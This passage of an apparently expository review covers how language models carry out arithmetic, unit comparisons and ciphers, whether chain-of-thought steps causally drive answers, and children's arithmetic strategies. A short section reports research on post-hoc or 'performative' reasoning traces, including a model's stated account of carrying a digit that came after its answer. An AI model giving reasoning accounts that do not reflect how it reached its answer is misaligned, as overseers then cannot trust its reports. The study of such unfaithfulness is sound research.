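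The researchers measured how close each comparison was with a "quantity margin":

QM = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units, and the logarithms are to base 10. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with unit sizes in metres, the margin is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04. It is negative because the second quantity is larger, and close to zero because the two quantities are close.

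All seven models were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was near zero. Comparisons between metric and imperial units tended to be harder than those within one system. The models also generally did better with "Which is larger, A or B?" than with "Between A and B, which is larger?", and with "centimeter" than with "cm", though neither difference held in every setting.

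The drop in accuracy when the margin is near zero doesn't identify the mechanism, because a model that converts both quantities to metres with some noise would show it too. Sasaki and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units, and found that errors cluster where the two cancel out. These are the same comparisons that have a margin near zero, since the margin is the sum of the two differences.

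Their regressions are more informative because they predict which answer the model prefers, including when it is wrong. The researchers measured preference as the average log-probability per token of the left-hand answer minus that of the right-hand answer. They fitted linear models to 20,000 comparisons and tested them on 5,000 others. They also looked separately at boundary cases, with margins between −0.2 and 0.2, where the larger quantity is at most 58 percent larger. The table shows the share of variance explained (R²) for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths:

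| Information given to the regression | All cases | Boundary cases |
|--|--|--|
| All heuristic cues | 0.886 | 0.687 |
| Which side has the larger number and which the larger unit | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Exact differences between the numbers and between the units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Quantity margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |

The margin hardly varies among boundary cases, so a straight-line formula based on it predicts almost the same preference for all of them. The score of 0.022 is therefore weaker evidence against exact conversion than it appears. The score of 0.763 is surprising because it comes from two cues that ignore how much larger one number or unit is than the other.

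Replacing 110 cm with 130 cm makes the left-hand quantity larger than 1.2 m but leaves both cues unchanged, because the left side still has the larger number and the right side the larger unit. The regression therefore predicts the same preference for both questions, although their correct answers differ. It could not predict boundary preferences this well if they depended mainly on random errors around the true margin. The model favours one cue, as a heuristic ensemble would.

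A consistent bias in converting units could have a similar effect. A model that treated a metre as 90 cm would wrongly choose 110 cm over 1.2 m. The regression with exact differences allows for some such biases because it can weight numbers and units differently, but it explained only 6.3 percent of the variance in boundary cases. However, Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that linear models may miss more complex combinations. A biased conversion followed by an abrupt choice between the two answers could also look like a response to the two cues.

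The two cues also explained most of the variance among boundary cases for imperial lengths (R² = 0.710), metric masses (0.723) and masses in mixed units (0.635). They failed for lengths in mixed units, where R² was −0.060, slightly worse than always predicting the average. This may be because some of these units are nearly the same size. A metre is only 9 percent longer than a yard, so knowing which unit is larger helps little. The full set of heuristic cues still reached 0.636 for these lengths.

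The researchers then tested whether the model uses the two differences internally. They used distributed alignment search to learn one set of directions in the model's activity for the difference between the numbers and another for the difference between the units. They took the number difference from one prompt and the unit difference from another, inserted both into the model's activity on a third prompt, and checked whether the model gave the answer that the new combination implies. At the last token of the second unit, the model gave that answer in 88 to 94 percent of cases at four layers between 8 and 20, compared with 50 percent by chance. Swapping the two complete quantities on a common scale worked less well at every layer they report, as did swapping each number and unit separately.

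This supports the claim that the model compares numbers with numbers and units with units, but not the claim that it does so heuristically. The two differences add up to exactly the quantity margin, so a model that computed both precisely would follow a compact algorithm. The researchers used this sum to determine the answer each swap should produce. The evidence for heuristics therefore comes from the regressions. Sasaki and colleagues say that their methods do not identify a unique mechanism.

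### A carry rounded with noise

Addition shows how a sound procedure can make patterned mistakes. A model that writes one digit per token writes the leftmost digit first, before any of the digits that determine the carry. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu et al., 2026) argues that models estimate the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it down.

They call this quantity the carry potential. At a given digit it is

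Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the ones digits to 11. The carry potential at the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and the answer, 651, starts with 6.

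If the last number is 184 instead, the tens digits add up to 19 and the ones digits to 9. The carry potential is 1.99, so the carry is still 1 and the answer is 699. With 185, the potential is 2.00 and the answer is 700. A tiny error in estimating the potential is enough to confuse these two cases, but the same error would not matter at 1.51.

Wen and colleagues assume that the model's estimate is Φ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the probability of a wrong carry is

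P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With σ = 0.05, the error rate is 42 percent at a distance of 0.01 from a whole number, 16 percent at 0.05 and 2 percent at 0.1.

The researchers compared this curve with the errors of Qwen3-4B on 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers. Off-by-one digit errors were common near whole-number values of Φ and rare between them. The fitted curve had an R² of 0.80, with a noise level σ of about 0.05. At the fifth digit, 93 percent of all errors were off by one. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B-IT showed the same pattern, with a somewhat weaker fit. The first and last digits did not follow it. The fitted noise rose to 0.12 with four numbers to add and 0.25 with five, so the curve predicts more errors on larger problems even if the language model uses the same method.

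Probes gave further evidence that the carry is the weak point. One probe read the last digit of the column sum from the model's final layer, and another read the carry potential. Recomputing an answer digit when it disagreed with these two values raised accuracy per digit from 86.3 to 89.6 percent. In a separate test, replacing the carry reading with its true value gave 96.0 percent accuracy, while replacing the column sum reading gave only 90.5 percent, so the column sums were mostly intact when the model made mistakes.

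Wen and colleagues also pushed the final-layer activity from the average for one digit towards the average for the next. Changing the model's answer took a smaller push for examples near a rounding threshold than for examples far from one. This is weaker evidence for a carry signal, because final-layer activity directly determines the output digit, so any push towards 5 should make 5 more likely.

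Rounding down the carry potential gives the right carry for every sum if the estimate is precise enough. Although this procedure is compact, its errors are highly regular, and they can resemble errors from other mechanisms. When a model adds two-digit numbers, a wrong carry in the tens digit makes the answer wrong by exactly 10. Most of GPT-J's wrong answers were also off by 10, but its periodic number code could explain them too.

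### A heuristic with errors in the same places

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) had already proposed a different explanation for carry errors, which is that a model looks only one column ahead. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds digit gets a carry only if the ones digits produce one. This heuristic ignores the ones digits, so the model has to guess whether the hundreds digit is 3 or 4.

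Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B made most of their errors in the leading digit on sums whose tens digits add to 9, where the leading digit depends on whether the ones digits produce a carry. They made these errors both with a carry, as in 246 + 155, and without one, as in 256 + 142. Linear probes could identify the last digit of the answer less than 24 percent of the time while the models were producing the first digit. Llama-3-8B's accuracy dropped similarly on six-digit numbers when a carry into its first three-digit token had to start beyond the next column.

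The heuristic's predicted accuracy is less convincing. Baeumel and colleagues calculated that it should get 97.4 percent of leading digits right in sums of two numbers, close to the 94.6 to 98.0 percent they measured. But they treated all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. A sum of 9 comes from 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, so with random digits the heuristic should guess on about 10 percent of problems and get about 95 percent right overall. Gemma did better, at 97.1 and 98.0 percent, which suggests that it uses at least some information from digits further to the right.

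Both accounts predict errors near carry thresholds, so the location of errors doesn't separate them. They differ when the tens digits add up to 9 and only the ones digits vary. The table gives the error rates that each account predicts for the carry into the hundreds digit, using a σ of 0.05 for illustration:

| Sum of ones digits | Carry potential | One-digit lookahead | Noisy carry |
|--|--|--|--|
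| 0 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 50% | 16% |
| 9 | 0.99 | 50% | 42% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 1.05 | 50% | 16% |
| 18 | 1.08 | 50% | 5% |

Baeumel and colleagues grouped their test sums by where a carry starts and whether it arrives, so their results do not show this difference. The curve in Wen and colleagues' results suggests a gradual effect, but it comes from newer models and sums of three numbers, so the older models may still have relied on the shorter lookahead.

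### Multiplication errors that keep the right parity

The carry model does not transfer to multiplication. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications, from single-digit problems to three-digit by four-digit ones. For products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, the best-fitting noisy carry curve had an R² of −1.74, much worse than a flat line at the average error rate.

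This doesn't rule out noise in the carries. When three numbers are added, the carry potential stays below 3, but in 99 × 99 it reaches 17. Noise might grow with the size of the carry, but the fitted curve uses the same noise level everywhere. Written multiplication also has several intermediate products, any of which could be wrong. Accuracy generally fell as the number of columns with a carry rose, so carries did have some effect.

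The wrong digits had a different regularity. Qwen3.5-2B produced 3,542 wrong tens digits, and 92.7 percent of them were even when the correct digit was even or odd when it was odd. By chance this would happen about 44 percent of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity. The effect varied greatly between models:

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct products |
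|--|--|--|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Almost all of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits have the correct parity, so carry errors of one unit, which always change parity, can explain very few of them. The model must have information about a digit's parity even when it gets the digit wrong, which fits the period-2 neurons found in Llama. But in the two highest columns of its largest products, 64 and 85 percent of errors were off by one, so one model can make different kinds of errors in different parts of the same answer.

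It is unclear why Llama and Gemma lack the effect. Llama still lacked it when spaces separated the digits so that each was its own token, and Gemma already tokenizes digits separately. Bolton and colleagues point out that both models may be too inaccurate, since near-random guesses would hide a parity signal. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-0.8B solved more problems than the 2B model yet had a much weaker effect.

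An ensemble with a separate rule for even and odd results would produce parity-preserving errors. A compact algorithm that computes a digit's remainders after division by 2 and by 5 and then combines them would also produce them if noise affected only the second remainder. For example, if the correct digit is 7, an error in the second remainder can only change it to 1, 3, 5 or 9. Parity-preserving errors are therefore evidence that parity has its own signal, but either mechanism could produce that signal.

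### Rare tasks and improbable answers

Another way to look for heuristics is to vary how familiar a task is while keeping the procedure the same. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 2 turns "cat" into "ecv". The rule is equally short for every shift, but a shift of 13 is much more common online, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions.

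*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ciphers that shift each letter by 13 or 2 places in the alphabet. GPT-4 was significantly better at decoding the more common shift of 13, even after the analysis controlled for the length and probability of the text. If GPT-4 counted places one at a time and made random errors, it would do worse on the shift of 13, which takes more steps. The result is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 relies on familiar cases than a general drop in accuracy on hard problems would be.

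*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses the same property of shift ciphers on a larger scale. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are common on the internet, so memorisation should produce peaks in accuracy at those values. Larger shifts require more intermediate steps, so noisy reasoning should become less accurate as the shift grows. A model could show both patterns. The paper reports signs of genuine reasoning alongside the effects of probability and memorisation.

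These results come from older models, which did much better on common tasks than on rare versions of them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model trained to work through problems in text before answering. Most of these gaps nearly disappeared. For example, o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 percent.

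Scores this close to 100 percent leave too few errors to compare, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", the model was better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded shifts of 13 and 12 about equally well when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but did better with 13 when the message was less likely. It also used far more tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, even where accuracy was the same. So the amount of reasoning can reveal a difference in difficulty that no longer shows in the final answers.

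The probability of the answer had a larger effect. On shift ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least likely messages to 92 percent for the most likely. McCoy and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to training on next-word prediction. They suggest it may arise as the model writes its reasoning or chooses between lines of reasoning.

A model can have a decoding procedure and still be sensitive to probability. Someone reading smudged handwriting also does better on ordinary sentences, because context helps them guess unclear letters. If a model usually decodes each letter correctly and uses context to choose the uncertain ones, it will correct some errors in likely messages and introduce errors into unlikely ones. Guessing whole sentences also cannot easily explain an accuracy of 47 percent on unlikely messages.

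The Vigenère cipher changes the shift from letter to letter according to a keyword. *CipherBank* (2025) reports frequent reasoning failures on this cipher in all models tested, including the early reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The cipher is less familiar than a simple shift and also takes more work, so either difference could explain the failures.

The same ambiguity affects other altered tasks. For example, 38 + 25 in base 9 is 64. An answer of 63 would suggest that the model fell back on base-10 addition, while 65 would look more like a slip in an unfamiliar calculation. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these errors. Failures on reworded problems are no easier to interpret, since Naganna and colleagues could correct most of Llama 3's failures on reworded calculations by copying activity from a version that the model solved.

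Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models often use external tools for larger calculations. A correct answer may then come from a calculator, in which case it gives little evidence of how the network itself would compute it.

### Which error patterns separate the mechanisms

Errors are most useful for telling the two mechanisms apart when the mechanisms predict different mistakes on equally difficult problems. The direction of errors often provides this evidence. Near a boundary, noise should push answers both ways, while a dominant cue pushes them one way, as in the metric comparisons. Mistakes far from any boundary would also be evidence against noise, if the amount that explains the other errors is too small to cause them. Lower accuracy near a boundary, on longer inputs or on rare tasks does not distinguish the mechanisms by itself.

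Comparisons between tasks work best when the more familiar task takes more effort. For example, a cipher with a shift of 13 is more common than one with a shift of 2, but takes more effort. Sorting words in forward and reverse order comes close, because both orders require the same comparisons between words.

Wen and colleagues made each model pick its most probable token every time, so the same sum should produce the same mistake on every run. The noise in their formula therefore represents influences the formula leaves out, not chance events inside the model. Even when their curve fits well, it predicts how often sums with a given carry potential fail, but not which of those sums will fail. If a simple feature of the digits predicted this on new sums, part of the apparent noise would turn out to come from a heuristic.

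## Chain of thought as a written-out algorithm over internal heuristics

A model that must answer immediately has one pass through its layers to find the first digit of a sum, including any carry. In chain of thought, it writes intermediate steps before the answer, and each written token becomes part of its input. The written steps could then follow an algorithm, with the model's internal heuristics producing each step. The heuristics would only have to solve small problems, and the written steps would combine the results to solve the larger one.

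### Long addition on a scratchpad

To add 4,786 and 2,947 in writing, a model can work from right to left and note every carry:

| Column | Sum, including the last carry | Digit written | Carry written |
|--|--|--|--|
| Ones | 6 + 7 = 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Tens | 8 + 4 + 1 = 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 7 + 9 + 1 = 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 7 | 0 |

The answer is 7,733. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, but each line of the table is one of only 200 problems, because there are 100 pairs of digits and the carry is either 0 or 1. A heuristic ensemble that gets these 200 right could add numbers of any length, as long as the model also finds the right column each time and stops at the right point.

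Each step needs to be very reliable, though, because errors build up. If the model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it gets 50 independent steps all right only about 60 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605). At 99.9 percent per step, this rises to 95 percent. A model that makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps can also reach 95 percent by catching and correcting nine out of ten mistakes.

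Heuristics may produce the same mistakes every time. Suppose a model is always wrong on 2 of the 200 possible column sums. With random digits, it gets about 60 percent of 50-column additions right, but repeating a failed step repeats the mistake. Checking the answer by subtraction would help more, because the model would be solving different problems.

### What written steps add to a fixed number of layers

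Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't directly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, or solve systems of linear equations of every size, unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the problem's size. Like the limit on tracking five cups, this result assumes limited numerical precision and that the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. However, a transformer of constant size can solve both problems if it writes out the steps. Five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations, with all numbers taken modulo a prime.

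Writing out the steps helps because each written token goes back in at the first layer. A solution with 100 dependent steps goes through the layers 100 times, so the computation gets deeper while the network stays the same size. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, networks that answered directly mostly scored below 60 percent, while networks trained on worked solutions learned the tasks and did well on longer inputs.

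How much a model gains depends on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for an input of n tokens:

| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|--|--|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Any finite automaton, including the five-cups task |
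| Any polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof makes the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. As *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains, the written tokens record the machine's state and the contents of its tape, and the transformer adds up the machine's past movements to find its current position. The result shows that suitable parameters exist, given an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture, but not that training will find them.

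*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit that applies to models however they were trained. If the chain is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, the model can do no better than the best procedure with a fixed number of passes. To test this, the researchers trained small transformers to track the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. With written steps, the networks were always right on sequences of up to 128 rearrangements. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced the steps, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the same as the 1.7 percent expected from guessing.

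The same task in words was hard for large models, even when they wrote out their steps. Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, solved 62 percent of problems with four rotations of an object and 29 percent with eight. Without a chain of thought, it solved at most 3 percent. The theorem does not explain this low score without a chain of thought, because the model did equally badly on two easier tasks that a fixed number of passes can solve in principle.

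### An automaton built from partial rules

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) studied how a model produces each written step. They trained a GPT-2-style transformer on the same 60 rearrangements and had it write the state after each one. Each new state depends only on the previous state and the rearrangement applied to it, so there are 3,600 possible pairs, 60 of which lead to each state.

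Activation patching showed that MLP layers do most of this computation. The last MLP layer contributed 72 percent of the rise in the correct state's logit, and Zhang and colleagues could assign 90.0 percent of its neurons to a particular resulting state. About 15.5 percent of the neurons matched all 60 pairs for their state exactly. The others matched less well, so they are closer to heuristics that together select the right state. This is good evidence for the proposal, since an ensemble of partial rules carries out each step of a compact algorithm. With only 3,600 pairs, however, the ensemble is hard to distinguish from a lookup table.

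The model relied on the last state it had written. When the researchers replaced that state with a false one, accuracy on the next state fell to 1.7 percent, while false states further back made almost no difference. The low score doesn't show whether the model failed to follow the procedure or followed it correctly from the false state, since either would produce a wrong answer.

Further training on sequences with false states raised accuracy to 89.6 percent. Probes could then read the true previous state from the model's activity, so the text was no longer the only record of the state. Training on solutions with missing steps let probes read states one or two steps ahead.

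The method did not work well far beyond the training lengths. After training on sequences of up to 20 rearrangements, the model got 99 percent of sequences of length 20 completely right, 24 percent at length 24 and none at length 30. The rules for updating the state are the same at every step, so the model may have had trouble finding the next rearrangement in the input.

Failures like this give some support to *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025), which argues from theory that chains of thought imitate patterns of reasoning from the training data. But a model that imitates column addition without mistakes has still added the numbers. The paper's objection matters most when the imitation works only for familiar lengths or formats.

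### Moving the working inside the model

Written steps can also teach a model a procedure that it later carries out without writing the steps. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two small transformers, each with two layers of four attention heads, to multiply four-digit numbers. One trained only on problems and answers, and got less than 1 percent of new problems right. The other started with worked solutions. The researchers removed eight more tokens from these solutions in each pass through the training data until only the problem and answer remained, and this model got 100 percent of new problems right.

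Each digit of the answer depends on several pairs of input digits. If a₀ and b₀ are the ones digits of the two numbers, a₁ and b₁ the tens digits, and so on, the running sum at position k is

ĉₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ + rₖ₋₁, over all i and j with i + j = k

where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the position before. The answer digit is the last digit of ĉₖ, and the new carry is ĉₖ/10 rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 8,331 × 5,015, the running sum is 3×5 + 3×1 + 1×0 + 1 = 19, so the digit is 9 and the carry is 1.

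The successful model stores information about these pairs at earlier tokens. In its first layer, each head attends to one digit from each number and outputs a weighted sum of their vectors, which identifies the pair but doesn't yet multiply the digits. When the model writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer fetch the pairs it needs. For the hundreds digit, two of the three pairs are stored at the token for b₂ and the third at the token for b₀.

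A linear probe could read the running sum much more accurately from the successful model's second layer than from the other model's. The successful model also represents digits with Fourier features of periods 2, 5 and 10, and six terms almost fully describe the digits in its final layer (median R² of 0.99).

The model trained without worked solutions learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit first, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits in between, and a network with 12 layers failed in the same way. When Bai and colleagues added a penalty for errors in predicting the running sum, the small network reached 99 percent accuracy, still without written steps. Two layers are therefore enough, but ordinary training fails to find the solution. The limits on fixed depth concern inputs of growing length, so this result doesn't conflict with them.

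Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to the distance between the digits that the model has to combine, but *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that this distance comes from writing the numbers in a line. It argues that if the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, every step is local and a network with 321 parameters is enough. On this view, chain of thought helps only partly, because it adds steps but keeps the one-dimensional layout.

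### Heuristics in the choice of the next step

Column addition fixes the order of the steps, but in most problems the model has to choose what to do next. Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024), in *First Heuristic Then Rational*, tested whether this choice depends on surface cues. In a typical problem, Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. The model has to work out how many Judy has. The mother's apples are irrelevant, but the sentence about them contains Judy's name.

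They first added one irrelevant sentence of this kind to grade-school maths problems. GPT-4 used the sentence in 35.5 percent of problems, compared with 21.1 percent when the sentence had no such cue. For PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, the figures were 57.9 and 18.4 percent.

The researchers then gave the models the correct beginning of a five-step solution and checked whether they continued with the relevant sentence or a misleading one. The models tended to choose the misleading sentence more often when more steps remained, and this pattern was clearest in PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Aoki and colleagues conclude that models can plan only a few steps ahead and rely on heuristics when the answer is further away. The study tested four older models and examined only their outputs. An irrelevant step also doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong, since a model can work out how many apples the mother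 has and still solve the problem. The reliability calculation therefore doesn't apply directly to these choices.

Newer reasoning models write much longer solutions and can reconsider a bad choice. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences each, by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They restarted the model 100 times from each sentence and compared its final answers when it wrote that sentence with those when it wrote something different. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or returned to an earlier point changed the answers more than calculations did.

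In a different test, the researchers stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer, and calculations changed its answer the most. The two results are compatible if the plan largely determines which calculations follow. In one problem, the model had to find the number of binary digits in the base-16 number 66666. It started by counting four binary digits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. That rule is a heuristic, because it works only if the first digit is at least 8. Here the multiplication is right but the plan is wrong, because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits, which makes the total 19.

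### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

He, Fan and colleagues also tested four reasoning models on harder mathematics. They let each model finish its chain, then replaced the chain with filler and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition. The models therefore needed something from the chain on most of these problems, but they still solved 13 to 33 percent of MATH-500 without it.

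Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling its tokens hurt accuracy as much as erasing the chain. To give its final answer, the model apparently only has to find the sentence that states it. Cutting the chain short gave a similar result. With only the first half of the chain, Qwen3-32B solved 33.3 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, and that half already contained the answer for 38.3 percent of the problems. These tests show where the model reads its answer, but not which earlier steps produced it.

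Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested individual steps. Their models followed chains of two to six made-up facts and wrote down each intermediate result. The researchers replaced the activity at one written result with activity from a run that had a different result there, and checked whether the model gave the answer that the new result implies:

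| Change to Qwen3-4B | Predicted answer |
|--|--|
| Activity at a written step | 76.9% |
| The same activity at a random position | 11.3% |
| Activity at the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Text of the written step | 88.2% |

Most steps therefore affect the answer in the way their content implies. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates how much the model relies on its steps. But part of the gap may come from the patching, because it changes one layer and leaves the original word's activity in earlier layers. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave the predicted answer in 68.4 percent of cases with two facts but only 29.7 percent with six. All of the tasks are artificial lookups, and the prompt told the models to write each step.

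In other tasks, the steps may accompany an answer the model has already settled on. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that this often happens in its tasks, based on tests that replace the chain with dots or insert mistakes into it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a version of DeepSeek-R1 asked to find the fastest of five runners. The model's estimated commitment to the right answer was 0.97 after the first step, and it then wrote ten more steps of correct calculations. The problem comes from MATH-500, a benchmark in which models can solve some problems without a chain.

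### What the text explains

A chain of thought can describe a procedure briefly and accurately without explaining how the model carries out each step. The scratchpad for 4,786 + 2,947 shows that the model added 8, 4 and 1 to get 13, but not whether it used a stored fact, periodic features or a set of range and last-digit rules. Finding out still requires analyzing neurons, though for column sums the analysis would have to cover only 200 cases.

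The text may also leave out part of the procedure. In another example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, the estimated commitment to the answer jumps from 0.00 to 1.00 between two written steps, so whatever settled the answer doesn't appear in the text. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls chains of thought "pre-interpreted" because they are already in ordinary language, but points out that they normally explain only systems that use them to reason. Claude's claim that it carried the one came after its answer, so the answer could not have depended on that text.

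A researcher can test this dependence directly by changing the tens column's carry in the scratchpad from 1 to 0. A model that uses the written carry should then write 6 in the hundreds column instead of 7. A model that still writes 7 must be getting the carry from somewhere else, such as the original digits.

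## Mixtures of strategies in human arithmetic

A child who adds 3 and 5 usually gives only the answer, so psychologists have to infer the steps from response times, mistakes and children's own accounts. Young children do use a compact procedure to add, but they reported using it on only about a third of problems. For about fifteen years, response times had seemed to show that they used this procedure alone.

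### A procedure that fitted the average

Groen and Parkman (1972) gave first graders small additions, the largest being 5 + 4, and timed how long they took to press a button with the answer on it. As Barrouillet and Thevenot recount in *On the problem-size effect in small additions* (2013), the best predictor of response time was the smaller of the two numbers. Each increase of one in that number added about 410 milliseconds. Groen and Parkman concluded that children start at the larger number and count up by the smaller one, so for 2 + 4 they start at 4 and count 5, 6. In this "min" procedure, the response time is

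T = b + a × min(x, y)

where a is the time per count and b covers everything else, such as reading the problem. The exceptions were ties such as 3 + 3, which children answered quickly whatever their size, apparently from memory.

Siegler reports in *Transitions in Strategy Choices* that later studies confirmed the pattern in Europe and North America, in standard and special education, and in individual children as well as groups. But he concluded that the min model was wrong. In his 1987 study, "The perils of averaging data over strategies", he timed young children and asked them how they had solved each problem. Averaged over all trials, response times again rose linearly with the smaller number. But the children reported five strategies, and most reported at least three. They said they had used the min procedure on only 36 percent of trials.

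A small invented example shows how the average can hide this. Suppose a child uses min counting on 40 percent of trials, taking one second plus one second per count, and recalls the answer in two seconds on the rest:

| Strategy | 6 + 1 | 6 + 2 | 6 + 3 | 6 + 4 |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Min counting (40% of trials) | 2.0 s | 3.0 s | 4.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Memory (60% of trials) | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
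| Average | 2.0 s | 2.4 s | 2.8 s | 3.2 s |

The child usually doesn't count, and needs a full second per count when it does. The averages still lie on a perfectly straight line, as if the child always counted and needed 0.4 seconds per count. No individual answer to 6 + 4 takes the average time of 3.2 seconds.

Siegler checked the children's reports by sorting the response times by reported strategy. On trials where children reported min counting, the min model explained 86 percent of the variance, more than it did for the whole data set. On trials with each of the other reported strategies, the model explained less than 40 percent. If the reports had been unrelated to what the children did, the model's fit would not have differed this way between strategies.

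Children's reports of their own strategies can still be wrong in individual cases. When Siegler and Jenkins followed children who were just learning to count up from the larger number, some said they had counted from one although they had audibly started at the larger number. The researchers therefore used video recordings as well as the children's explanations to identify strategies.

Sorting trials by strategy also gives a better estimate of counting speed. In *Connecting process models to response times through Bayesian hierarchical regression analysis*, Behrens, Kühn and Jäkel (2024) fitted a counting model to data from 200 seventh graders, using only the 1,786 of 6,855 correct trials on which the children reported min counting. The model gives each count a random duration, so more counts make response times both longer and more variable. The researchers caution that response times alone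 rarely show whether mental steps happen one after another or in parallel.

### Choosing between memory and counting

If children have several strategies, something has to determine which one they use. Siegler and Shrager proposed a model in 1984 that makes this choice without a separate supervisor. It stores associations of different strengths between each problem and possible answers, including wrong ones. For 5 + 3, these might be 8 but also 6, 7 and 9. To solve a problem, the model goes through these steps:

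1. It draws an answer from memory, with a probability proportional to the strength of that answer's association with the problem.
2. It compares the strength of the association with a confidence threshold.
3. If the association is stronger than the threshold, the model states the answer. If not, it can try memory again, and eventually falls back on counting.
4. It strengthens the association between the problem and whatever answer it stated.

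In Siegler's example, the association between 2 + 1 and 3 has a strength of 0.80, out of a total of 1.00 for all answers, so the model draws 3 in 80 percent of attempts. With a threshold of 0.5 and only one attempt, it would answer from memory 80 percent of the time and count the other 20 percent, because no wrong answer could pass the threshold. With the same threshold, it would always count to solve 3 + 5 if the strongest answer to that problem had a strength of only 0.3.

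In the more general version that Siegler describes, memory competes with counting from the start. The model records how fast and accurate each strategy has been, both on the particular problem and overall, and chooses strategies in proportion to the strength this record gives them. It gives new strategies temporary bonus points so that they get tried before they have a record.

Children may prefer different ways of counting for 9 + 1 and 5 + 5. Counting from one takes ten counts for either problem, while the min procedure, which counts on from the larger number, takes one count for 9 + 1 and five for 5 + 5. Young children find it harder to count on from an arbitrary number than from one, so the saving on 5 + 5 may not make up for the extra difficulty. The simulation learns to use the min procedure more on 9 + 1 and, for a while, counting from one more on 5 + 5, as kindergarteners and first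 graders do.

Accurate counting strengthens the right answer until the simulation can recall it and no longer needs to count. In a multiplication version, the simulation got 8 × 9 wrong on eight of its first ten attempts, but by the end of learning it was right 99 percent of the time. Its slower methods had produced 72 more often than any other answer.

Early mistakes can also persist after children switch from calculating answers to recalling them. Children who work out 8 × 4 by repeated addition sometimes add one 4 too few or too many and get 28 or 36. These kinds of error are common when children recall answers and when adults answer under time pressure. An error that looks like a calculation slip can therefore come from memory.

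### Overlapping waves

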